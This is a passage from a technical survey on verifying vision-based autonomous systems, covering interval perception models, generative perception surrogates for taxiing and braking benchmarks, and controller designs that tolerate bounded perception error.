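Narrower bins contain fewer images, but the detection rate varies less within each one. In one of their tests, the rate falls with distance along a known curve, from 62 per cent at 30 m to 38 per cent at 40 m. Suppose 1,000 images are spread evenly over this stretch. A single 10 m bin gives a 95 per cent interval of 47 to 53 per cent, which has to widen by 24 points each way to allow for the change in rate across the bin, giving about 22 to 78 per cent. A 2 m bin in the middle has only 200 images, so its interval is 43 to 57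 per cent, but it widens by just 5 points each way, to 38 to 62 per cent. Still narrower bins would eventually have too few images to be useful.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator, with the YOLO11 detector and a parked car as the obstacle. They built their models from 181,000 detection results, collected over 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s. They then ran the braking system 500 times from a distance of 50 m and a speed of 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which puts the true probability of a safe stop between about 30 and 38 per cent. The range their model gave for this probability contained the whole interval at every bin width they tried. The range from plain distance-dependent frequencies never contained the true value, and confidence intervals without the widening worked only for small bins.

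Sampling error can hardly explain the plain model's failure in the wider bins, because a 5 m bin holds about 4,300 results, enough to fix a frequency to within 1.5 percentage points. Changes in the detection rate within the bins are one likely cause. Repeated errors may be another, since the results come from only 500 approaches, with eight or nine consecutive images from each, and the confidence intervals treat them all as independent. The proof also assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this largely held in their tests and leave the theory behind it to later work.

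Intervals give some protection against persistent errors. The worst-case calculation can use a different probability at every step, so it covers any dependence that keeps the chance of each error, given all earlier events, inside its interval. It does not cover glare that raises the chance of a misreading from 11 per cent to nearly 100, because that is far outside the interval.

### Testing the table against a new environment

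An interval model built at one airport may not suit another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a step that estimates whether the model suits a new setting. They start, much as Cleaveland and colleagues do, with intervals for the probability of each estimate in each bin. They then prove that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

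Checking whether the old model still applies in a new environment requires new labelled runs. The analysis starts with a prior in which every set of error probabilities is equally likely, updates it with the new counts, and draws many samples from the updated distribution. The share of samples that fall inside the old intervals estimates the probability, 1 − γ, that the old model still applies. The bound β then carries over with confidence 1 − γ.

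For TaxiNet, the check would start from the old interval for the probability of reading a right-pointing aircraft as left, which is about 9 to 12 per cent. If TaxiNet misreads 20 of 100 such images from a new airport, the probability that the true rate lies in the old interval is only about 1 per cent, so the old result doesn't apply there. If it misreads 11, the rate looks unchanged, but the probability is still only about a third, because 100 images are too few to estimate the rate that precisely. The tester then needs a couple of thousand images or a wider interval, and a wider interval weakens the safety bound β.

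To combine the probabilities for each bin into one for the whole system, Peper and colleagues consider taking the lowest, which is the cautious choice, but find that a few bins with little data can drag it down. They prefer the median, which separates familiar from unfamiliar environments well in their two case studies, a synthetic waypoint task and a simulated car that uses a camera to climb a hill. But the median is too lenient for a safety claim, because it can be high even when the model is wrong in almost half of the bins, and those could include the ones at the taxiway's edge.

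## Replacing the camera with a model that produces images

Error tables and perception contracts leave images out of the proof. Another approach keeps the perception network unchanged but replaces the camera with a model that produces an image for any given state. Researchers call this model a perception surrogate. Its inputs are the state and usually a few more numbers that represent everything else that can change the image, such as light or worn paint.

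Joining the surrogate to the perception network gives one larger network. For the small taxiing network, the 128 pixels become an internal layer, and the only inputs are p, θ and two numbers for other variation between pictures. "All pictures from 2 m off the centreline" can then be defined exactly as everything the surrogate can produce when p = 2 and the other three inputs lie anywhere in their ranges. Those ranges form a box, which a network verifier can handle. The proof then depends on whether the surrogate produces the pictures that the camera would take.

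### A generator small enough to verify

Katz and colleagues built their surrogate as a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator with a discriminator. The discriminator learns to estimate the probability that a picture is real rather than generated, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator rates as real. Both networks also receive p and θ, so the generator has to produce a picture that fits the state. The generator's other two inputs are random numbers between −1 and 1 with no assigned meaning. They are meant to capture differences between pictures of the same state, mainly whether the camera sees a painted dash or a gap.

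The training data were the 10,000 X-Plane pictures described earlier, reduced to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels. A convolutional generator learned to imitate them well, but most verifiers required a simpler network. Katz and colleagues therefore tried two ways of training a replacement with four layers of 256 units.

Training the replacement against the finished discriminator led to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of picture that fool the discriminator. The replacement produced only pictures of the gaps between dashes, so a proof that used it would have been valid but nearly worthless. Training it to copy the large generator's pictures pixel by pixel, with a small reward for fooling the discriminator, worked much better. In simulations from nine starting positions, the aircraft followed similar paths with the generated pictures and with the real X-Plane ones.

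### From steering limits to safe starting states

The proof then has four steps:

1. Divide the states, up to 11 m and 30 degrees either way, into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. Each is 17 cm wide and 0.47 degrees high.
2. For each cell, let a verifier find the smallest and the largest steering angle that any state in the cell and any variation can produce. The verifier keeps splitting the box of inputs until it knows each limit to within 0.0001.
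3. Combine these limits with the edges of the cell to get a rectangle that contains every possible next state, and list the cells that the rectangle touches.
4. Mark every cell beyond 10 m, where the runway ends. Then mark every cell that has a marked cell among its successors, and repeat until nothing changes.

If F(c) is 1 for a marked cell and 0 for an unmarked one, step 4 solves

F(c) = the largest F(c′) among the successors c′ of c

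for every cell on the runway. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway, as long as the camera's pictures are ones the generator can produce. The unmarked cells cover the full width of the runway at small heading errors. The marked cells on the runway lie near its edges and belong to aircraft that point outwards. Some of those aircraft might still recover, since a mark only means that the proof failed.

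Katz and colleagues also followed the cells forwards from all starts within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of its direction. The reachable set shrinks for 16 seconds, or 80 m of taxiing, then settles into an invariant set near the centreline, where the aircraft stays indefinitely. However, an aircraft that starts at the very edge and points outwards will roll off the runway before it comes back. Cai and colleagues later ran the same method from the same starts and found that the set settled after 22 seconds, but they don't explain the difference.

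### Measuring what the generator can produce

The proof covers the real aircraft only if the surrogate can produce every picture the camera takes. If the surrogate also produces pictures that no camera would take, the proof is still valid but harder, because it has to cover more cases than necessary.

Katz and colleagues use recall to measure how much of the training set the generator misses. For each training picture, a verifier finds the closest picture the generator can produce. Distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so turning one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, as does changing all 128 pixels by about 0.09 each. Recall at a distance r is the share of training pictures that have a generated picture within r. The generator that copied the larger one had clearly higher recall than the collapsed one. Its worst match was for a training picture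 near the edge of the state range, where the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle in the closest generated picture.

Recall also helps to justify a change that Katz and colleagues made after their first verification results. Those results showed that the generator often produced pictures with odd artefacts when its variation numbers were close to −1 or 1. They narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the possible pairs, and recall hardly changed. Without that evidence, the change would look like tuning the test until the controller passed. But recall is measured only against the generator's own training pictures, so it can't reveal anything missing from those 200 m of runway.

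### Looser and tighter reachable sets

The four steps treat the steering angle and the state as if they varied independently, which makes the sets too large. For example, the cell containing the example start from the first section, 5 m from the line and pointing 10 degrees away, runs from 4.98 to 5.16 m and from 9.84 to 10.31 degrees. With perfect estimates, the headings after one second would lie between 1.64 and 2.03 degrees. Step 3 gives a range twice as wide, from 1.43 to 2.24 degrees, because it combines the cell's lowest heading with the strongest correction, which the controller makes only at the highest heading. Rounding the result up to whole cells widens the range further.

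Cai and colleagues reduced both kinds of excess by using a verifier that tracks how the steering depends on the state, and by joining two steps of the loop into one network without rounding between them. For one example cell, the number of cells reachable after two steps fell from 55 to 25. The final band around the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 240. On a grid with cells twice as wide and high, the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the older method could not.

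Analyzing single steps this way took 51 hours of computing, and analyzing pairs of steps took 3,955 hours. Each extra step adds another copy of the generator and the controller, and two more variation numbers.

### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder test, in which a car must stop before hitting a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to the obstacle, up to 60 m, and the speed, up to 30 m/s. A 100 × 100 grid divides these states into 10,000 cells. A GAN produces a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale image from the distance and four numbers that vary the image. One network estimates the distance from the image, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second.

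Analyzing one step at a time could not prove any cell safe. For example, a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at less than 0.3 m/s advances at most 1.5 cm in a twentieth of a second. That is still enough for the set of possible states to touch the next cell, which is 60 cm wide. The analysis rounds the set up to whole cells, so the car could then be anywhere in that next cell. Because this repeats at every step, the calculation allows the car to advance 60 cm every twentieth of a second, or 12 m/s, until it hits the obstacle.

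Joining two steps proved 384 cells safe, and joining three proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 others, which left 3,868 cells, or 38.7 per cent, undecided. When the controller acted only ten times a second, the undecided share fell to 7.4 per cent because the proof rounded less often, although simulations found slightly more crashes.

The benchmark includes very little variation in the pictures. Cai and colleagues list the four numbers that control this variation as draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the proof covers only values within 0.01 of zero. All four draws would fall in that range about four times in a billion. The benchmark is a good test of how a verifier handles large networks over many steps, but this narrow range makes it a poor test of whether the brakes work in changing light.

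### One picture for each state

The narrow range reflects the difficulty of choosing one. A GAN's variation numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which range corresponds to, say, an ordinary week of weather. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by removing the numbers. A world model is a network that learns to produce what a system would observe, and the one in this paper produces exactly one picture for each state.

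They train it to minimise

picture error + λ · (difference between the controller's two commands)²

where the two commands are those that the controller gives for the real picture and for the generated one. The second term matters because pictures can look alike and still lead to different commands. In one task, a car has to climb a hill. Adding the term cut the average error in the command from 0.248 to 0.018, while the picture error rose slightly.

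With a large λ, however, the model fits the given controller and no longer the camera, as Geng and colleagues point out. At λ = 100, the picture error was 3 to 11 times as high as without the term, yet the simulated runs still followed the real ones closely. Anyone who retrains the controller would have to check such a surrogate again. Geng and colleagues chose λ = 0.1.

On four tasks (balancing a pole, climbing a hill, swinging up a pendulum and braking), their reachable sets were between 2 and 637 times smaller than those from a GAN. But they define the camera as a function of the state, so each state has only one correct image, and any variation a GAN adds is noise. The comparison shows that unnecessary variation enlarges the reachable sets, but it doesn't show that a surrogate can do without variation on a runway, where an aircraft at the same p and θ may have either a painted dash or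 a gap in view. Given only p and θ, a model trained to minimise squared pixel error would produce the average of the two, a faint continuous line that never appears in the camera's images. Julian and colleagues' aircraft left the taxiway by crossing the centreline in such a gap.

### Variation with a physical meaning

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) restores the variation but makes each variation number a physical quantity. In its colour model of the braking scene, the only such number is the sun's height, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over that range covers conditions that are easy to understand.

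The state determines the layout of the picture, and the sun changes its appearance near the end of the process. If h is one channel of the last internal layer and z is the sun's height, the model replaces h with

(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions that it learns, and then adjusts the finished picture in the same way. Apart from this product, the model contains only operations that ordinary verifiers can bound, and the product has a standard bound too. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 pictures in 240 simulated approaches, trained the model on 150 of these approaches and kept the other 90 for validation and testing. Training takes about 30 seconds.

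This design is less suited to outdoor scenes because the formula brightens, dims and mixes existing patterns but doesn't move them. That would make it hard to reproduce a shadow that crosses the image as the sun moves, like the one that disturbed Boeing's TaxiNet in the afternoon.

In another respect, the proof is stricter than it needs to be. The sun stayed fixed during each training run, but the proof allows it to jump from the horizon to overhead between pictures. The proof is harder as a result, but it covers any real sequence whose individual pictures the model can produce.

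### Deciding all 10,000 cells

Akinwande and colleagues also wrote a new verification procedure, which tries cheap methods before expensive ones:

1. Simulate 5,000 random starts in each cell. One confirmed crash marks the whole cell as unsafe.
2. For every other cell, bound the reachable states step by step until the car has certainly stopped.
3. If the bounds are too loose, tighten them and split the cell into smaller pieces.
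4. Join several steps into one calculation, as Cai and colleagues did.
5. Work backwards from the collision. If the states that could still lead to a crash don't overlap with the states that the car can have reached by then, the cell is safe.

| Surrogate and study | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
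| Grey GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

(A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. Cai and colleagues give the 374 hours for the version that brakes ten times a second, so the two figures for the grey benchmark are not directly comparable.)

On the grey benchmark, working backwards proved 3,774 cells safe, step-by-step bounds proved 2,208, and splitting and tightening added 551. Joining several steps, the idea behind the earlier progress, proved only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why. The difficult cells took most of the time, with about 880 GPU-hours spent on the last 20 per cent of the grid and about 160 on the first 80 per cent.

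This complete result uses the older GAN rather than the new world model. It settles the benchmark but covers little variation in the images, because the GAN's variation numbers are still within 0.01 of zero.

Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe because of the car's braking limit. In the benchmark's equations, the car can slow down by at most 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By that calculation, about 3,300 of the 3,464 unsafe cells contain starts from which even full braking from the first moment comes too late. The controller and its perception can be at fault in only about 150 cells, all of them close to the braking limit.

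### The colour version and the cost of attention

Verification with the colour GAN that Cai and colleagues released needs more memory than an Nvidia H100 processor has. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN, which has 3.86 million parameters, with their own world model, which has fewer than 29,000, and decided 82 per cent of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They expect the whole grid to take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the remaining cells are as hard as those of the grey benchmark.

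They also replaced the network that estimates the distance. The released one uses attention, a type of layer that weighs each part of a picture by its relation to the other parts. Verifiers have no efficient way to bound these layers, so Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network instead. They measured the difference by giving three networks about 10 GPU-hours each, starting from the same block of cells:

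| Distance network | Adjustable numbers | Cells proved safe | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Released size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

For networks of equal size and accuracy, attention roughly doubles the computation needed for a proof. The large attention network makes less than half the error of the other two networks but needs about 12 times as much computation per cell as the convolutional one. For now, a developer who wants a proof has to accept a less accurate network or a very long computation. The proofs also have a small gap, because Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds allow for every rounding error in the software.

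### Sharper runway pictures

For taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues report only how closely the generated pictures match the originals, and give no new safety proof. They trained their model on about 8,000 of Katz and colleagues' 10,000 pictures and tested it on about 1,000 others. The typical error per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), was 0.032. The older generator's error was 0.041, even though its training data included the test pictures. A world model with about a fifth as many parameters as that generator also did better, at 0.037.

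The braking comparison also favours the world models, but it is less fair because the colour model received the true height of the sun for each test picture, while the GANs ran with their variation numbers set to zero. Only Cai's group knows which pictures those GANs were trained on.

An error of 0.032 per pixel may be too large. In the adaptive stress testing described earlier, changes of at most 0.028 per pixel made a closely related network steer the aircraft off the taxiway. A search chose those changes to do the most harm, which isn't true of a surrogate's errors, but similar images still don't guarantee similar steering commands.

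### Cameras and lidar described by geometry

Some scenes are simple enough to describe without training data. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) describe the camera's geometry for an aircraft approaching a runway. They represent the runway as two straight edge lines, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. A pixel is white if an edge line passes through it and black otherwise. They turn this description into a network whose weights they set by hand, and connect it to the controller.

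The difficulty is perspective. A point that is X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance proportional to X/Z from the middle of the picture. The networks that verifiers handle best consist of straight pieces and can't compute a division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by changing the coordinates. In place of the aircraft's position and pitch, they use the places in the picture where the ends of an edge line appear. If these are (a, b) and (c, d), a pixel at (x, y) lies on the line when

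(b − d)x + (c − a)y + (ad − bc) = 0

For a fixed pixel, only the last bracket contains products of the new coordinates. The paper adds ad − bc as a fifth coordinate, so everything that remains is a weighted sum.

The proof works in the opposite direction from Katz and colleagues'. For each small region of states, the aircraft's equations of motion determine which control commands are acceptable, and the verifier then checks that the joined network gives only those commands. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that learned surrogates have no formal guarantee, since their makers only test them on samples. Their own camera model is exact for a scene of two clean lines, but a photograph of a runway also contains grass, markings, haze and other aircraft. The proof would apply to a real landing only if something first reduced the photograph to those two lines, and that step would need its own guarantee.

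Geometric models suit lidar better than cameras because a lidar scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of many rays, and the colour of the surface and the light in the room matter much less. Suppose a robot with a fixed heading is x metres from a straight wall. A ray at an angle α to the shortest path to the wall measures a distance of x/cos α. With α = 60 degrees, the reading is 4 m when the robot is 2 m away and 3.8 m when it is 1.9 m away. The reading is a linear function of the robot's position as long as the ray hits the same wall.

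*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2019) divides the robot's surroundings into regions in which every scanner ray keeps hitting the same surface. Inside a region, the scanner acts as an extra linear layer in front of the controller's network, and a solver can work out which regions the robot may enter next.

For a vehicle that turns, α changes with the heading and the readings are no longer linear in the state. Ivanov and colleagues (2020) studied this harder case using a small racing car whose network steers from lidar readings, and found that the verification tools of the time could handle about 40 rays. The geometry is correct only if every ray returns from the first surface it meets. Glass and polished surfaces can violate this condition by letting the pulse through or reflecting it elsewhere, and the scanner then reports a distance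 that is much too long.

### What each surrogate leaves out

| Surrogate | What can vary at a fixed state | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' generator | two numbers without a set meaning | other runways, weather and times of day |
| Cai and colleagues' GANs | four numbers, very close to zero | nearly all the variation they can produce |
| Geng and colleagues' world model | nothing | any difference between two pictures of one state |
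| Akinwande and colleagues' colour model | height of the sun | clouds, rain, moving shadows, other streets |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry's camera | nothing | everything except the runway's edge lines |
| Lidar geometry | nothing | lost or reflected rays, objects missing from the map |

The proof in every row covers only the pictures or scans that the model can produce. None of the taxiing proofs above would have revealed the failures of Boeing's TaxiNet in early-morning light. TaxiNet also failed at runway crossings, and the generator could produce a crossing only if the 200 m of runway it was trained on contained one.

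As a partial remedy, Katz and colleagues suggest that future work let each generated picture also vary by some pixel noise. If every real picture lay within a distance r of a generated one, a proof that allowed changes up to r would cover the real pictures too. But changing all 128 pixels by 0.028 gives a distance of 0.32, so for a network as sensitive as the one in the stress tests, a proof would fail whenever r reached that value. The noise would also bring back the 128 inputs that the surrogate was meant to remove.

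Katz and colleagues' proof depends on the generated pictures only through the lowest and highest steering angle in each cell. It therefore still holds for a real picture that looks nothing like a generated one, as long as the network's steering angle stays between those limits. The limits form a perception contract on steering commands, which a tester can check by counting how many labelled camera pictures lead to an angle outside the range for their cell. As with the other contracts, that count is based on a sample. Proofs that join several steps don't provide such limits for each step.

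## Designing the controller to tolerate a bounded perception error

The methods described so far take a controller as given and check whether it is safe. An engineer who has a bound on the perception error can instead design a controller that stays safe for every error within that bound. Such a controller has to be more cautious, which reduces its performance more as the bound grows.

### Braking for an obstacle

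The car in the previous section's emergency-braking benchmark can decelerate at up to 7.93 m/s². At constant deceleration a, a car with speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 25.2 m at 20 m/s and maximum deceleration. The controller gets a new distance estimate every 0.05 s, and the car covers 1.0 m between two estimates. With perfect estimates, the controller has to brake as soon as the estimate falls below 26.2 m, because by the next estimate the car might have less than 25.2 m left. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) also separates the reaction distance from the braking distance, and notes that the road's grip limits the deceleration, so a wet road needs its own value of a.

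Now suppose the estimate may be wrong by up to ε metres in either direction. The obstacle may be ε metres closer than it seems, so the car has to brake when the estimate reaches 26.2 + ε metres. If the estimate is instead ε metres too low, the car brakes 26.2 + 2ε metres from the obstacle and, under full braking, stops 1.0 + 2ε metres short of it.

| Largest error ε | Brakes at an estimated distance of | Stops short by up to | Highest safe speed at an estimated 30 m |
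|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 26.2 m | 1 m | 21.4 m/s |
| 1 m | 27.2 m | 3 m | 21.1 m/s |
| 2 m | 28.2 m | 5 m | 20.7 m/s |
| 5 m | 31.2 m | 11 m | 19.5 m/s |
| 10 m | 36.2 m | 21 m | 17.4 m/s |

Easing off the brakes as new estimates arrive helps only partly, because the car still has to treat every estimate as ε too high and so may stop 2ε short of the obstacle. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) uses the same stopping formula to calculate the highest safe speed from a measured distance, and has the car brake whenever it exceeds that speed.

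Early braking can also be dangerous. In the simulated braking study in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), perception errors made the car brake too soon, and it collided with the car behind it. So an engineer can't just choose a generous ε. The distance networks in the braking benchmark have average errors of 0.17 to 0.38 m, but ε has to cover the largest error, which may be many times the average.

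### Keeping a linear system near its training data

An earlier section used Dean, Matni and colleagues' condition for linear systems to check a loop, and the same condition can also guide the loop's design. The system's dynamics must be known, while the network estimates only part of the state, such as the position.

Dean and colleagues use a technique called system level synthesis to choose the loop's response directly, whereas a designer normally chooses the controller's gains and then computes the response. In a linear loop, the state at each step is a weighted sum of all past disturbances and perception errors. Some controller can produce a given set of weights exactly when the weights satisfy certain linear equations, and those weights then determine the controller. An optimisation program can therefore search over the weights and limit G, the factor by which the loop turns perception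 error into motion.

As before, R is the largest error on the training data, s is the rate at which the error can grow away from them, and d₀ is the system's greatest distance from them with perfect estimates. If s holds up to a distance r from the training data, the limit is

G ≤ (1 − d₀/r) / (s + R/r)

This guarantees that the system never leaves the region in which s holds. In the taxi loop, G is 1.009. With r = 8 m and R = 0.5 m, the loop can tolerate errors that grow by up to 0.68 m per metre if the planned path stays within 2 m of the training positions, but only 0.19 m per metre if the path goes 6 m away from them.

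For a system that follows waypoints, the condition becomes a budget:

(s + R/r)·G + (Δ/r)·T + q/r ≤ 1

Here Δ is the largest step between waypoints, T is the loop's gain from those steps to tracking error, and q is the distance of the waypoints from the training data. A controller that reacts less to the camera has a smaller G but usually follows the waypoints less closely, which raises T. Better perception or an easier route allows both G and T to be larger.

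The value of s comes from sampling densely around each training point and taking the steepest growth in error. The true growth might be steeper between samples. Dean and colleagues derive a margin for this, but it depends on an assumed limit on how quickly the error can change from one sample to the next.

Two more experiments had the same outcome as the earlier CARLA test with a neural network. In one, a weighted sum of pixels located a white circle on a black background. In the other, visual odometry matched each new dashboard image from CARLA to one of about 200 stored images with known positions. Visual odometry can fail abruptly when it matches the wrong features, which would violate the assumption about s, but the robust runs showed no sign of this. The simulated vehicle moved like a point mass that the controller pushes in two directions, so the test is better evidence about perception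 than about steering a real car.

### Barrier functions

A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so a linear model fits it poorly. For nonlinear systems, engineers often use a barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. From every safe state, some control must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the state cannot cross.

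For the braking car, a suitable h is the distance left over after an emergency stop, d − v²/(2a). With α(h) = ch and an acceleration of u, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(ch/v − 1)

With c = 1 per second, a car traveling at 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle has an h of 14.8 m and has to brake at 2.1 m/s² or harder. As h falls to zero, the required braking rises to the full 7.93 m/s². A safety filter applies this condition to the commands of an ordinary controller. It passes on any command that satisfies the condition and replaces any other with the nearest one that does.

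The filter needs the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, evaluate the condition at the estimate instead and subtract an extra term:

(rate of change of h at the estimate) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −α(h at the estimate)

The three constants limit how quickly parts of the condition can change with the state. L₁ applies to the change in h without control, L₂ to α(h), and L₃ to the effect of the control on h. Each constant times ε is the most that its part can differ between the estimate and the true state. So if the inequality holds at the estimate, the original condition holds at the true state.

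If the car knows its speed exactly, only α(h) is uncertain and the extra term is cε. This amounts to subtracting ε from the estimated distance. With ε = 5 m, the car at an estimated 40 m has to brake at 4.1 m/s² instead of 2.1. If the speed is uncertain too, so is the effect of the brakes on h, and the term with |u| appears. A harder command then also adds uncertainty. (The theory assumes continuous control, so the 1.0 m for the update interval comes on top.)

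The error bound can also show where to collect training data. For some learning methods, the error at a state is at most Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the state, σ reflects the noise in their labels, and L reflects the smoothness of the problem. If Lγ is 0.1 and σ is 1, keeping the error below 0.2 requires 100 examples within that distance, and lowering the limit to 0.15 requires 400. Data should therefore be densest where the barrier condition tolerates the least error, which may be far from where the system usually operates.

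The group tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. With a constant offset of 0.2 in the pitch angle, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe set, but the robust filter kept it inside from the same starting state. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and pitch. The program estimated the constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ from the steepest slopes between grid points, so the true values might be higher.

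*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) later used this kind of barrier function as part of a larger estimation and control system. The theory assumes that a single measurement determines the whole state. This assumption fails for a single photograph of a moving car, which shows the car's position but not its speed.

### Planning a route with room for error

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) uses a network to estimate only what the image shows, such as a car's position and heading. An observer estimates the speed by simulating the car's dynamics and correcting the simulation with each new estimate from the network.

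Their guarantee uses contraction theory, which studies systems whose trajectories converge. Suppose that the controller shrinks the distance D between the actual and the planned state at a rate λ, while disturbances push them apart at a speed of at most W. Then

D(t) ≤ D(0)·e^(−λt) + (W/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

With λ = 0.5 per second and W = 0.2 m/s, a car that starts on the plan stays within 0.4 m of it. This defines a tube around the planned route. W includes the effect of wrong state estimates on the controller. The observer's error obeys a similar inequality, in which the limit on the perception error is one of the disturbances. (In the full theory, D is a weighted distance whose weights may vary with the state.)

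The planner builds routes from random samples and keeps only those whose tubes avoid every obstacle. The tubes must also stay inside a trusted domain, where the controller and observer converge and the training data support the bound on the perception error. Dean and colleagues' linear method keeps the system near its training data by limiting the controller's response, whereas this method also restricts where the system may go.

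The method requires known dynamics, apart from a bounded disturbance, and the planner must be given the obstacles' positions. Standard optimisation can find the required weights for polynomial systems with up to about 12 state variables, but larger systems need learned weights. In simulations, a car, a drone and a robot arm reached their goals safely with this method, while planners that ignored the trusted domain or the estimation error could be unsafe.

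### VISION-SLS: choosing a route for its view

Contraction-based planning avoids states where the network's error has no bound, but it applies a single bound throughout the trusted domain. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) lets the bound vary with the state and optimises the route and the controller together, so the route can favour states where the perception error is smaller.

A new image first passes through DINOv2, a pretrained general-purpose vision network. A smaller network then reduces the features to a few numbers and is trained to make them match a linear function of the state. The training also favors making the full state recoverable from these measurements over several steps. A network trained to reconstruct the whole image would also keep details that don't matter for control, and these would increase the error.

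To set the limit on the error, Leeman and colleagues next compare the network's output with the linear function on labelled images and fit a polynomial b(x) that should lie above the differences. The fit may leave some outliers above the curve, but it incurs a penalty for them.

The planner extends system level synthesis to nonlinear dynamics. It repeatedly linearises them around the current plan and adds a limit on the linearisation error. At every step, the plan has to satisfy

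planned clearance ≥ sum of the worst effects of all earlier disturbances and perception errors

The worst effect of each perception error is proportional to b at the planned state where the camera takes the image. A route through well-lit or unobstructed places therefore has a thinner tube. Since the planner also penalises thick tubes, it will take a detour for a better view if this makes the tube thin enough to justify the detour. Designing the estimator and the controller separately, as in the LQG regulator, rules out such detours because the controller then treats each estimate as true.

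In one simulation, a car crosses a parking lot under an overhead camera, and a nearly opaque patch hides the middle of the lot. The planned route goes around the patch. Training used 300,000 images, and computing the 4.5-second route then took 3.6 seconds. The table gives the share of runs that broke a constraint, with 750 runs per entry.

| Task | VISION-SLS | Route planned as if estimates were perfect | Seeks better views, but keeps no safety margin |
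|---|---|---|---|
| Point that moves between light and dark areas | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Car with overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Drone with onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid robot doing a backflip, no camera | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The safety margin evidently matters more than a route with a better view, since the controller that ignored perception error when choosing its route also completed every run of the drone task, although its tubes were thicker. The humanoid test has 59 state variables but uses joint angles and the body's position and orientation instead of images, so it shows that the planner can handle a large system but does not test vision. On a model racing car with a 64-ray lidar, VISION-SLS was safe in all runs, compared with 93 per cent reported for an earlier method.

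In the hardware test, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot drove through an office using its onboard camera. It stayed inside the computed tubes and avoided the furniture in all three runs. At 95 per cent confidence, three successes rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent.

### Does the error bound hold where the controller goes?

All four designs rely on the error staying within its bound wherever the controller takes the system. The condition on G and the trusted domain address drift into unfamiliar states, but not changes in the surroundings. All four designs treat the image as a function of the state, apart from bounded noise and, for Chou and colleagues, a known map. On a runway with moving shadows, a bound measured in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon, even if the aircraft follows the same path.

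The fitted bounds have exceptions even under fixed conditions. In the parking-lot task, a bound fitted to 50 calibration images covered 91.4 per cent of 500 test states, and using 500 images raised this to 99 per cent. At 99 per cent coverage, a 30-step run would still have a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss if misses were independent. The guarantee rules out collisions, but 12 of the 750 car runs broke a constraint, so either an error exceeded its bound or another assumption failed. In the Segway test, the robust filter kept the Segway safe, but the theorem did not cover that run because the largest error was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2.

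*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes a network trained to put an ellipsoid around each estimate so that it should contain the true value. The training penalises both misses and large ellipsoids. On a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the test ellipsoids missed the true value. A controller that used the ellipsoids landed safely, while one without them failed. But the quadcopter's camera takes 60 pictures a second, so if the system used every one, a 0.2 per cent rate would mean a miss about every eight seconds.

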